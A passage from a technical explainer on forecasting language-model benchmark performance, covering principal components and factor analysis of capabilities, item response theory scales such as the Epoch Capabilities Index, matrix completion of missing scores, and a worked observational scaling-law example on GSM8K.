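where n is the number of parameters, w shows how strongly size affects each capability, and ε is the remainder. The capability scores then determine the benchmark scores through x = Lf + e. Two models of the same size can therefore have different capabilities, and a model can do unusually badly on one test without a large fall in its capability scores.

Kearns first converts each accuracy into a log-odds value that allows for guessing:

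log[(score − chance) / (1 − score)]

On a test with two answer choices, random guessing scores 50% on average. A score of 60% becomes −1.39, 75% becomes 0 and 90% becomes +1.39. A linear model of the transformed scores can therefore represent the S-shaped relation between capability and accuracy.

Kearns fitted four versions of a five-factor model, with and without the log-odds conversion and with and without size. In the version with neither, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the subtasks share. In the version with both, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. He relates the first to counting and simple parsing, the second to reasoning and a feel for language, and the third to keeping track of a situation over several steps. He concludes from including size that the single dominant factor is an illusion.

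Kearns's own results suggest that the log-odds conversion split the dominant factor, rather than the addition of size. The model with the conversion but without size had factors of 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as the full model. Adding size improved two statistical criteria that weigh fit against complexity, but the model without it matched the data slightly more closely. Size also still explains 38%, 55% and 42% of the variation in the three large factors of the full model, compared with 47% for the dominant factor that Kearns rejects. This is expected in a model that treats size as a cause of capability, but it means that the new factors are also related to size.

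### Errors on held-out subtasks

Kearns then compared the methods' predictions. He left out one subtask at a time and calculated five capability scores per model from the other 18, once with his model and once with PCA. He fitted a line from these capability scores to the results on the missing subtask, using only the 80% of models that did worst on it, and predicted the results of the top 20%. A third method predicted from model size alone. The table gives the mean squared errors on the top 20% for eight subtasks and the average for all 19. The errors are on the log-odds scale, not in percentage points of accuracy.

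| Held-out subtask | Structured capabilities | PCA | Size alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penguins in a table | 0.08 | 0.09 | 1.11 |
| Date understanding | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.02 |
| Ruin names | 0.35 | 0.97 | 1.82 |
| Navigate | 0.50 | 1.26 | 3.93 |
| Sports understanding | 1.61 | 1.38 | 2.04 |
| Hyperbaton | 2.47 | 2.34 | 4.39 |
| Web of lies | 4.84 | 5.50 | 7.08 |
| Temporal sequences | 5.88 | 10.09 | 25.29 |
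| Average of all 19 | 1.16 | 1.47 | 3.56 |

The structured model had the lower error on 12 of the 19 subtasks and PCA on the other seven. The temporal sequences subtask alone accounts for about 70% of the difference between their averages. Without it, the averages are 0.89 and 0.99. Kearns reports that the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.64). His test treats the two sets of errors as unrelated samples, although both methods predicted the same subtasks. Comparing the errors subtask by subtask gives p ≈ 0.18, which still does not establish an advantage.

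The two methods were also compared on different inputs. Kearns applied PCA to the raw accuracies, as Ruan and colleagues do, but fitted his own model to the log-odds values. Some of his model's advantage may come from the conversion to log-odds rather than from its treatment of size or error. Running PCA on the log-odds values would show whether it does.

Predictions from model size alone had the largest error on all 19 subtasks, and their average error was 2.4 times that of predictions from PCA capability scores. This is the strongest evidence in the table, and it counts against the claim that PC-1 is little more than size, because the PCA scores must contain useful information that parameter counts lack.

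### Capability scores as predictors

Ruan and colleagues can reply that a good predictor doesn't have to measure one pure ability. Kearns accepts much of this and says his results are only a tentative criticism of observational scaling laws as scaling laws.

If an analyst replaces three capability scores with three different mixtures of them, from which the originals can be recovered, the fitted curve will have different weights but its predictions will be identical. The names "general", "reasoning" and "programming" therefore have no effect on the forecast.

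In response to reviewers, Ruan and colleagues tried non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes each model's scores as a sum of parts with no negative weights. Because a part can add to a score but never reduce it, the parts are easier to name. One resembled reasoning and another language understanding, and the parts generally grew smoothly with compute within each model family. But two of the parts were correlated with each other, and the method does not rank its parts by importance, so there is no obvious order in which to drop them. The check shows that negative weights are not necessary for the relation with compute, but it does not establish that the parts are real abilities.

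The forecast depends on how many capability scores are used, but not on what they are called. If the Claudiness pattern is real, predictions of performance on a computer-use task from PC-1 alone would be too low for Claude models and too high for OpenAI models such as GPT-4o. Adding PC-2 could correct this if the fit included enough models of both kinds.

### Choosing the number of components

A common rule is to keep enough components to explain a fixed share of the variation, such as 95%. The rule is easy to apply but does not account for the target task. A component can explain little of the variation between models and still be essential for one task, as PC-3 was for three-digit subtraction.

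Parallel analysis instead keeps the components that are larger than chance would produce. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers with the same number of rows and columns as the real one, calculates the components of each, and compares each real component with its random counterparts. In Epoch AI's data this left one clear component and a borderline one. Kearns found five factors, or six after he removed the effect of size. For Ilić's table the method suggested two factors, while three other criteria suggested one. He kept one, because the two factors correlated at 0.8 and the tests that defined the second had little in common.

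Error on held-out models is the most relevant criterion for choosing the number of components in an observational scaling law. Ruan and colleagues compared one to four components on all their tasks. Three gave the most reliable predictions overall, and two or three did best on the agent tasks. They used the same held-out models to make this comparison and to report accuracy, so the reported errors may be slightly too low. Their later check on newer models avoids this problem because they had already published the formulas with three components.

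An analyst can also avoid it by choosing the number of components before looking at the final test models. With 47 models available for fitting, for example, the analyst could fit curves with one to four components to the weakest 35 and compare their errors on the other 12. If three components do no better than two, two is the safer choice, since each extra component adds a weight to estimate from the same few models. The analyst can then refit the chosen version to all 47 models and test it on the stronger models that were set aside.

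## Placing models on one scale when they took different benchmarks

Principal component analysis needs a score in every cell of the table. Ruan and colleagues nearly had such a table because one leaderboard had tested most of their models on the same benchmarks. No such table exists for the newest models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks and could fill only 7.6% of the cells. Dropping the models and benchmarks with the fewest results left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the cells filled.

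Keeping only the models that have a score on every chosen benchmark would leave very little data. The largest complete blocks in the smaller table contain 42 models on 4 benchmarks, 11 models on 7, or 6 models on 13. Filling each gap with the benchmark's average would not help much, because the filled-in values would outnumber the real scores by more than three to one.

The gaps are also not random, because developers often report newer models on different benchmarks from older ones. The average score on a hard new benchmark therefore comes mostly from strong models. Filling in a weak model's missing score with that average would make the model look far more capable than it is.

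### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Schools have the same problem when pupils sit different exams. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, solves it by estimating each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together. Its simplest form, the Rasch model, gives the probability of a correct answer as σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic curve. A pupil whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. A common extension gives each question its own slope, because some questions separate strong and weak pupils more sharply than others.

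Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply this idea to whole benchmarks. They model the score of model m on benchmark b as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability a model needs to score 50%. The slope α_b is how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model one unit above a benchmark's difficulty scores 73% if the slope is 1 and 95% if it is 3. The more a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty, the shallower its slope.

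Epoch AI, where most of the paper's authors work, compares the scale to Elo ratings in chess, which can rate both players and puzzles. The formula doesn't include training compute or release dates, so any trend in capability over time comes from the scores, not from an assumption about progress.

In the following example, every slope is 1, and three models took two benchmarks:

| Model | Score on X | Score on Y | Capability |
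|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | no score | 0 |
| B | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| C | no score | 50% | 4 |

Model A scores 50% on X, so its capability equals X's difficulty. If A is at 0, X is at 0 too. Model B's 88% on X has log-odds of about 2, so B is two units above X, at 2. B's 12% on Y has log-odds of about −2, so Y is two units above B, at 4. Model C scores 50% on Y, so it is also at 4. A and C share no benchmark, but the formula predicts that C would score 98% on X and that A would score 2% on Y.

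The link between A and C depends on the slopes and on B, the only model with scores on both benchmarks. If Y's slope were 2, B's 12% would put Y only one unit above B, and C would be at 3. A second model with scores on both benchmarks could show which slope is right. For a model with a capability of 1, the formula predicts about 5% on Y if the slope is 1 and about 2% if it is 2. A three-point difference near the bottom of a benchmark can therefore move another model by a whole unit, which is roughly the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the scale of Ho and colleagues.

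### Fitting the scale

Ho and colleagues estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once by least squares, choosing the values that minimise the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. They also add a penalty for large values (L² regularisation, with a strength of 0.1). Without it, a model that scored 100% on every benchmark it took would get an infinite capability, because the logistic curve approaches 100% but never reaches it.

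The scores alone can't determine where zero lies or how large a unit is. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so every predicted score stays the same. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. Unless the analyst fixes the zero and the unit, two fits could give the same model very different numbers while predicting the same scores. Ho and colleagues fix them by setting the difficulty of Winogrande, the common-sense test, to 0 and its slope to 1. Using other benchmarks as the reference changed the estimates very little.

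Their data came from Epoch AI's benchmarking hub. They excluded models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, since such models do little to link benchmarks. This left 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, which is about 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs and an average of seven scores per model. The formula has 253 free values to estimate from these scores.

The curve runs from 0 to 100% and doesn't account for guessing or wrong answer keys. A score of 25% on a benchmark with a slope of 1 always places a model 1.1 units below the benchmark's difficulty, so a model that only guesses on a four-choice test can look more capable than it is. Wrong answer keys make very strong models look less capable than they are.

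### How well one number fits the scores

The formula explains an average of 71% of the variation between models (R² = 0.71) on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to these same scores, so the percentages measure how well a single number summarises existing results, not how well it predicts new ones.

Their ten-fold cross-validation is a better guide to prediction. They repeatedly hid a tenth of the scores, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the hidden ones. The mean squared error was 0.0098, or a typical error of about 10 percentage points. A straight line cut off at 0 and 100% gave almost the same error as the S-curve, 0.0095. The data therefore support a single capability scale more clearly than they support the exact shape of the curve.

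Ho and colleagues also compared their scale with results they had not used to build it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models on long tasks, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes about half the time. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of METR's models to fit a line predicting the logarithm of the time horizon from capability, then checked it on the others. It had an R² of 0.85.

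The same procedure with scores from GPQA Diamond, the science test, gave an R² of 0.75, and the median R² for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, and a high R² is easier to get with so few models. A combined scale is therefore more useful here than most single benchmarks, partly because it covers more models.

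The fitted line is

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 · C_m − 4.58)

so an increase of 0.19 in capability doubles the time horizon. The formula gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, and about 3 hours for GPT-5, with 2.65.

The residuals, the differences between actual and predicted scores, show where models specialise. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the two developers have different priorities. The pattern agrees with the "Claudiness" component in Epoch AI's principal component analysis, but that analysis used nearly the same data, so the match is not independent confirmation.

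### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's regularly updated version of this scale. To avoid small decimals, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the capabilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C_m − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

The table applies this conversion to capabilities from the paper, using the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the highest reasoning setting of GPT-5. Epoch AI's published values differ slightly because they come from newer data.

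| Model | Capability in the paper | Converted to the ECI scale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125 |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 129 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.81 | 130 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 137 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 150 |

One unit on the paper's scale is about 24 ECI points. The zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between models are meaningful, and an ECI of 150 is not 20% better than 125. Equal differences have the same effect on the log-odds of a given benchmark score, but they may not be equally important in practice. When the index was launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

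A model needs at least four benchmark results to receive an ECI. The benchmarks must have scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI leaves out rankings based on Elo ratings.

Because Epoch AI fits all the values together, a new benchmark can change the score of a model that never took it. Suppose that in the earlier example a fourth model, E, took only Y and scored 50%, which puts it at 4. Then someone runs B and C on a new benchmark, Z, where B scores 50% and C scores 73%. If Z's slope is also 1, these scores put C only one unit above B, while the scores on Y put C two units above B. The least-squares fit puts the gap somewhere between the two. With all slopes held at 1 and no penalty, it lowers Y's difficulty from 4 to about 3.5, and E drops with it, although E's score on Y hasn't changed. New scores can also shift the two models that anchor the scale, which would rescale every other value.

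An analyst should therefore record the date of an ECI download and take all values in a table from the same release. A one-point change between releases does not show that anyone has retested the model.

Estimated capabilities also depend on which benchmarks are used. Ho and colleagues compared estimates from benchmarks that major developers report with estimates from benchmarks they do not report. The reported benchmarks gave estimates 0.12 units higher on average, almost as much as the gap between o3 and GPT-5. Developers may be optimising for the benchmarks they report. The test does not rule this out, but random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences of similar size (average p = 0.22), so an arbitrary choice of benchmarks can shift the estimates by that much.

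### Whether one number is enough

A single score for each model can't show that one is better at programming and another at interpreting images. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this, but chose a single score for simplicity because few people had tried to combine so many benchmarks. They argue that it still predicts most benchmark results well.

Epoch AI partly addresses the problem by using separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. These indices need only two benchmarks in the subject, so they can be noisier than the general index.

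Comparisons with people pose a harder problem. Most people do very well on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI but score near chance on graduate-level science questions, and many models show the opposite pattern. Placing both on one line would make it impossible to reproduce both results. A Bayesian version of the index from 2026 therefore gives each model and each group of people four abilities:

score = g + (1 − g) · σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

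Here θ₁ to θ₄ are the abilities, a₁ to a₄ show how much a benchmark depends on each, d is its difficulty and g is the score from guessing. "Bayesian" means the method produces a range of plausible values for each ability instead of a single best estimate. The four abilities correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long agent tasks, and older question-answering tests. This version predicted left-out scores much better than a one-ability version.

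However, only 6% of the cells in its table contained scores, or about six per test-taker, which was too few to determine the four abilities on their own. Repeated runs of the fit produced different sets of abilities until the model also included the assumptions that human experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new release in a line of models probably improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the groups of people and 18 older or smaller models differently on the agent ability.

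The second assumption also makes the four-ability version less suitable for checking whether a new release is an improvement, because an expected improvement is already built into it. An analyst who only wants to predict scores can accept such assumptions if they reduce the error on left-out results, but anyone who wants to say how good a model is at "science" has to justify them.

Two dimensions may be a reasonable compromise when comparing only models. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some scores in their table and predicted them using different numbers of dimensions, the error was lowest with two and rose with more. Their table had no human results, so it left out the contrast between models and humans, where a single scale fails most clearly.

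### Averages and individual questions

Item response theory normally uses the result on each question, but Ho and colleagues use only the average score on each benchmark. MMLU, with about 16,000 questions, therefore counts as one observation per model. Splitting MMLU into two equally hard halves would double its influence on the fit, even though the models and questions would be the same. Ho and colleagues accept this because many benchmarks have only average scores available, and using only those with question-level results would have left a much narrower range of tests.

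Benchmark averages can hide large differences between models. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) cites Yang and Wang's finding that models with identical accuracy can disagree on 16% to 66% of the questions. It also cites Sha and Zhao's BenchScope, which found about five times as many dimensions in question-level results as in benchmark averages.

*Messier* gives some idea of how much this affects a general ranking. It is a collection of 923,158 records from 30 agent benchmarks, with results for 11,891 individual tasks. Krsteski and colleagues calculated capability scores from it, and the resulting ranking had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the ECI, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The two methods therefore agree on which models are broadly stronger but not on every pair. Some of the disagreement may arise because *Messier* covers only agent tasks, while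 the ECI covers many other kinds. Averages seem adequate for a general capability score but are a weaker basis for predicting success on one particular kind of question.

The rule that turns individual checks into a score also affects a benchmark's apparent difficulty. HarveyAI-Lab, a set of 1,000 legal tasks in *Messier*, has about 60 checks per task, and an agent succeeds only if it passes all of them. An agent with a 95% chance of passing each check, independently of the others, would complete only about 5% of the tasks. The formula would give this benchmark a very high difficulty, even though the agent would pass about 95% of the checks.

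### Overstated difficulty of new benchmarks

Ho and colleagues think their method probably overstates the difficulty of the newest and hardest benchmarks. Most models score near zero on them, where the S-curve is almost flat, so it is hard to tell from their scores how far away the steep part is.

Suppose the best available model has a capability of 0 and scores 5% on a new benchmark. A slope of 1 with a difficulty of 3 fits this score, and so does a slope of 2 with a difficulty of 1.5. For a future model with a capability of 2, the first pair predicts 27% and the second predicts 73%. Scores of 2% or 3% from weaker models would help only if they were precise, but on a benchmark with 50 problems, each problem changes the score by 2 percentage points.

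This problem mainly affects predictions for the benchmark itself. A strong model's estimated capability also depends on its other results. Ho and colleagues report wider uncertainty for the hardest benchmarks. The problem shrinks once a few models score between about 20% and 80%. Until then, an analyst should treat the benchmark's estimated difficulty as a rough guess and try several slopes before predicting when models will do well on it.

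### Filling the gaps by matrix completion

Some researchers predict the missing scores directly, without a capability scale. Their method, matrix completion, comes from recommender systems, which use the ratings of people with similar tastes to predict how a person would rate a film. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) applied it to BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, treating models as viewers and tasks as films.

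Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models*, used a table of 72 models and 29 tasks in which 56% of the cells had scores. Their simplest version, matrix factorisation, gives each model a list of hidden numbers p and each task a list q, and predicts the score as

score ≈ p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + p_k q_k

The computer finds the numbers that best reproduce the known scores, then uses them to calculate the missing ones. The Rosetta Stone formula is closely related, because on the log-odds scale it becomes α_b · C_m − α_b · D_b, one product of a model number and a benchmark number plus a constant for each benchmark.

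Zhang and colleagues tested four versions on scores that they had left out:

| Method | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 9.5 |
| Neural network instead of the sum of products | 8.9 |
| Neural network with added facts about models and tasks | 7.9 |
| Facts about models and tasks only | 8.6 |

The facts include a model's parameter count, amount of training data and family, and the ability a task is meant to test. The last version can make a prediction for a model that has no benchmark scores. Part of the error comes from the data, because published scores for the same model on the same task differed by up to about 10 points between sources, and Zhang and colleagues kept only one of the scores.

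The researchers also compared their method with compute scaling laws on large models such as Llama-2 70B. When the large model had no scores yet, the scaling law had the lower squared error, although its predictions clustered around 50% and barely distinguished between tasks. When the researchers supplied the model's scores on two tasks, their method had the lower error. The comparison supports first running a few benchmarks that need little compute more than it supports replacing scaling laws altogether.

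Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a similar tool, BenchPress, for newer models. It converts percentages to log-odds and starts from the model's average and the benchmark's average. It then adds a correction based on two hidden numbers for each model and two for each benchmark. To find them, it holds the model numbers fixed while solving for the benchmark numbers, then does the reverse, and repeats.

With half of a model's known scores hidden, BenchPress's median error was 4.6 points. In a stricter test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the results of 27 newly released models from five known scores each, using only data from before each model's release, and the median error was 4.8 points. These medians are not directly comparable to the much higher average errors of Zhang and colleagues, because a median ignores the size of the largest errors. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the median partly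 because a few very large misses would have dominated an average.

Tests of this kind can only use published scores. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026), which applies a pretrained network to BenchPress's table and others, also has to leave cells that were already empty out of its tests. If developers have withheld poor results, the error on those cells could be larger than the error measured in these tests.

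*CollabEval* (2026) corrects for biased predictions by running the new model on some of the prompts. It predicts the results on the remaining prompts from related models' results, then calculates a bias-corrected estimate with a confidence interval. This takes more computation than using published scores alone, but the interval makes it easier to decide whether to run the full benchmark.

An analyst can use capability scores from the Rosetta Stone method or from matrix completion in place of principal components. The published ECI includes dozens of benchmarks, so anyone who wants to predict scores on one of them should first refit the scale without it.

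## Fitting the curve to a target task

Once each model has a few capability scores, the analyst can fit the curve that predicts results on the target task. Ruan and colleagues set out the method in three equations, and only the third needs results from the target task.

### The three equations

The first equation links benchmark scores to capability scores:

B_{i,m} ≈ γ_i · S_m

B_{i,m} is the score of model m on benchmark i. S_m is the model's list of capability scores, three by default, and γ_i holds benchmark i's weights in the three principal components. The dot means multiplying each capability score by its weight and adding the results. Rearranging the equation gives S = γB, the calculation from principal component analysis.

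The second equation links capability scores to training compute within one model family f:

S_m ≈ θ_f · log(C_m) + ν_f

C_m is the model's training compute, θ_f is how much each capability score rises as compute grows, and ν_f sets the family's starting level. In Ruan and colleagues' fits, a tenfold increase in compute raises PC-1 by 0.52 in Llama-2, 0.43 in Qwen1.5 and 0.13 in OPT. They interpret θ_f as a family's efficiency, but the range of models probably matters too. All eight OPT models score between 25% and 27% on MMLU, about what random guessing would give, so MMLU adds almost nothing to their PC-1 scores however much they improve.

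The third equation links capability scores to the error rate E_m on the target task:

log(E_m / (1 − E_m)) ≈ β · S_m + α

β holds one weight for each capability score and α is a constant. Neither has a subscript f, because the method assumes that they are the same for every family. The published formulas predict accuracy instead of error, which only reverses the signs of β and α.

Substituting the second equation into the third gives an ordinary compute scaling law for each family, a straight line in log(C_m) with slope β · θ_f and intercept β · ν_f + α. Fitting this line separately for each of 21 families would require estimating 42 numbers, and it would be impossible for families with only one model in the table, such as Mistral. The third equation has four numbers to estimate, regardless of the number of families.

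### The fitting procedure

The algorithm has six steps:

1. Fill in any missing base benchmark scores.
2. Rescale the target score so that it runs from 0 to 1.
3. Extract the principal components and calculate each model's capability scores S.
4. Fit E = h · σ(β · S + α), where σ is the logistic curve and h is between 0.8 and 1.
5. Calculate P = β · S + α for each model, which reduces its capability scores to one number for this task.
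6. Choose a reference family, fit the line P = w · log(C) + b to its models, and use the line to convert every model's P into equivalent compute.

In step 4, the computer searches for the values of β, α and h that minimise the sum of squared differences between actual and predicted scores. Comparing the scores themselves makes it possible to include models that solve nothing. Their log-odds are minus infinity, which would cause problems for the simpler method of converting scores to log-odds and fitting a straight line.

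The new parameter, h, is the highest error rate the curve can reach, so the lowest possible accuracy, or floor, is 1 − h. For AgentBoard, a collection of agent tasks, the fitted h is 0.97, so predicted accuracy never falls below 3%. In most fits h is 1, which puts the floor at zero. The lower limit of 0.8 on h probably prevents the fitted floor from being so high that it hides real progress among weak models.

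The formula has no matching parameter for a ceiling, so predicted accuracy always approaches 100% as capability increases. On a benchmark with many faulty tasks, the analyst should remove those tasks or add a ceiling to the formula.

### Random guessing and the floor

Random guessing on questions with four answer choices scores 25% on average. An analyst who fits a curve with a floor of zero to such scores will underestimate how fast they will rise.

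Suppose the true relation is score = 0.25 + 0.75 · σ(x), where x is capability, and the analyst has results only for two weak models, at x = −4 and x = −2.

| Capability x | True score | Curve with a floor of zero |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 26% | 26% |
| −2 | 34% | 34% |
| 0 | 63% | 42% |
| 2 | 91% | 51% |

The curve with a floor of zero fits both weak models exactly, but its prediction for the strongest model is 40 points too low. Measured from chance, an increase from 26% to 34% is a rise from 2% to 12% of the available range, but it looks like slow progress on a scale that starts at zero.

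The remedy is to rescale the scores in step 2, as Finnveden did:

rescaled score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

After this correction, the two weak models score 1.8% and 11.9% (log-odds of −4 and −2), and a curve through them correctly predicts the scores of the other two. Ruan and colleagues corrected each task in BIG-Bench Hard separately before averaging the tasks. The parameter h could not replace this correction on a four-choice test, because it can create a floor of at most 20%, and guessing scores 25% on average.

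### A worked example

GSM8K, the school mathematics test, is a convenient target because Ruan and colleagues left it out of the inputs when they predicted it. In May 2024 they published this formula for accuracy on GSM8K when the prompt contains eight examples with written-out reasoning:

P = 5.03 · MMLU + 2.04 · ARC-Challenge − 0.10 · HellaSwag + 0.96 · Winogrande + 1.75 · TruthfulQA − 2.39 · XWinograd + 2.58 · HumanEval − 4.77

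P is the log-odds of a correct answer. The fitted h is 1, so the predicted accuracy is simply σ(P). The formula combines β with the component weights γ, so it takes benchmark scores as they are, written as fractions of 1. Ruan and colleagues list these scores for the three Llama-2 models and for Qwen1.5 7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

| Benchmark | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Llama-2 70B | Qwen1.5 7B |
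|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.4380 | 0.5434 | 0.6983 | 0.6197 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.5307 | 0.5811 | 0.6732 | 0.5418 |
| HellaSwag | 0.7774 | 0.8097 | 0.8733 | 0.7851 |
| Winogrande | 0.7403 | 0.7664 | 0.8374 | 0.7127 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.3898 | 0.3417 | 0.4492 | 0.5108 |
| XWinograd | 0.7549 | 0.7868 | 0.8245 | 0.7524 |
| HumanEval | 0.1280 | 0.1829 | 0.2988 | 0.3476 |

For Llama-2 7B, multiplying each score by its weight gives

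P = 2.203 + 1.083 − 0.078 + 0.711 + 0.682 − 1.804 + 0.330 − 4.770 = −1.64

and for Llama-2 70B

P = 3.512 + 1.373 − 0.087 + 0.804 + 0.786 − 1.971 + 0.771 − 4.770 = 0.42

The predicted accuracies are σ(−1.64) = 16% and σ(0.42) = 60%. The same calculation for Llama-2 13B gives −1.01, or 27%.

The next step is to fit a line relating P to training compute. Ruan and colleagues measure compute in units of 10²¹ FLOP and use base-10 logarithms, so Llama-2 7B, trained with 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, has the value log₁₀(84) = 1.92. Using the logarithm of the raw FLOP count instead (22.9 for Llama-2 7B) gives a prediction of 100% for every model.

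| Model | Compute (10²¹ FLOP) | log₁₀ of compute | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 84 | 1.92 | −1.64 |
| Llama-2 13B | 156 | 2.19 | −1.01 |
| Llama-2 70B | 840 | 2.92 | 0.42 |

The averages are 2.347 for log-compute and −0.744 for P. To find the slope, take each model's distance from both averages, multiply the two distances together and add up the three products, which gives 1.092. Then divide by the sum of the squared log-compute distances, 0.536. The slope is 2.04 and the intercept is −0.744 − 2.04 × 2.347 = −5.53:

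P = 2.04 · log₁₀(C) − 5.53

These values match those Ruan and colleagues published. At this slope, ten times more Llama-2 compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^2.04, or about 7.7. Predicted accuracy reaches 50% where P = 0, at 5.1 × 10²³ FLOP. That is enough compute to train a model of about 43 billion parameters on Llama-2's 2 trillion tokens.

The formula gives Qwen1.5 7B

P = 3.117 + 1.105 − 0.079 + 0.684 + 0.894 − 1.798 + 0.897 − 4.770 = 0.05

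which is a predicted accuracy of 51%. To express this in Llama-2 compute, solve the line for C:

log₁₀(C) = (0.05 + 5.53) / 2.04 = 2.74

The result is about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Qwen1.5 7B used 1.68 × 10²³ FLOP, so a Llama-2 model would need about 3.2 times as much compute to match it on this task. That Llama-2 model would have about 45 billion parameters if it were trained on 2 trillion tokens, as the real Llama-2 models were.

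An error in one input can change the results considerably. If a different harness raised Qwen's MMLU score by 5 points, P would rise by 0.25. The predicted accuracy would go from 51% to 57%, and the equivalent compute would increase by a third.

### What equivalent compute can and cannot mean

Phi-2, which was trained partly on synthetic text, gives a stranger result. The same formula predicts an accuracy of 69% and an equivalent compute of 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 56 times the compute that Ruan and colleagues list for it. The compute estimate also depends on extending the Llama-2 line beyond the family's largest model, because it exceeds the compute used for Llama-2 70B.

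Some of Phi-2's advantage comes from its low score on XWinograd, which has a negative weight in the formula. Phi-2 scores only 53%, where guessing gives about 50%. If it had scored 75%, like Llama-2 7B, its predicted accuracy would drop to 57% and its equivalent compute to 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Scores on the common-sense and language benchmarks mostly rise together, so one of them can get a negative weight in the fit, offset by larger weights on the others. The negative weight is therefore not evidence that weak multilingual skills help a model with mathematics. It does little harm to predictions for models with the usual pattern of scores, but it can distort predictions for unusual ones.

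Ruan and colleagues also chart the weights for this target, showing +0.89 for XWinograd, 2.90 for MMLU and 3.68 for HumanEval. The individual weights therefore seem to depend heavily on details of the fit. An analyst who wants to know which benchmarks matter for a task should refit the formula several times, leaving out a different model family each time, and trust only the weights that stay roughly the same.

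Equivalent compute also depends on the target task. Entering the same benchmark scores into two other formulas from the paper gives these results:

| Target task | Qwen1.5 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K with written reasoning | 5.4 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| BIG-Bench Hard with written reasoning | 5.1 × 10²³ | 9.2 × 10²³ |
| Three-digit subtraction | 6.2 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²² |

Qwen1.5 7B is equivalent to a similar amount of Llama-2 compute on all three tasks, but Phi-2's equivalent compute for subtraction is about a fifteenth of its figure for GSM8K. The subtraction formula gives XWinograd a large positive weight, so Phi-2's low XWinograd score, which raised its GSM8K figure, lowers its subtraction figure. A claim that a model is equivalent to a certain number of Llama-2 FLOPs should therefore name the task.

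The reference family needs known training compute and at least two sizes, preferably more. P should also rise linearly with log-compute within the family. Ruan and colleagues chose Llama-2 because it was widely used and met this condition on their tasks. For agent tasks, they used the chat versions of these models. If no suitable family exists, the analyst can stop after step 5, because equivalent compute makes a forecast easier to interpret but does not change the predicted score.

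### Comparing two prompting methods

Equivalent compute is most useful for comparing two curves on the same axis. To measure the benefit of written-out reasoning, Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to GSM8K results with plain prompts and another to results with written-out reasoning. The line for plain prompts, 1.09 · log₁₀(C) − 4.77, is about half as steep as the line for reasoning.

At the compute of Llama-2 7B, the two lines give accuracies of 6% and 17%. At the compute of Llama-2 70B, they give 17% and 61%, so the benefit grows from about 10 points to 44. A researcher who tested the technique only on 7B models would greatly underestimate its value for larger ones.

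Self-consistency, in which a model writes several solutions and gives the most common answer, adds less. Ruan and colleagues compared five solutions with one, and their fitted lines show a gain of 4 points at Llama-2 7B's compute and 11 points at Llama-2 70B's.

They also redrew the curves for written-out reasoning with other families as the reference. The Phi models and DeepSeek-Coder, a family trained mainly on code, start to benefit with less compute than the other families, but their gains grow more slowly.

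### Choosing which models to run

Fitting an observational scaling law doesn't require training new models, but it does require running the new benchmark on enough models to fit the curve. When running the benchmark is expensive, a few well-chosen models can give almost the same result as several dozen.

Ruan and colleagues choose the models with a criterion from the statistics of experimental design, known as V-optimality. It selects the set M, within a maximum number of models, that gives the smallest value of

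Tr(SᵀS · (S_MᵀS_M)⁻¹)

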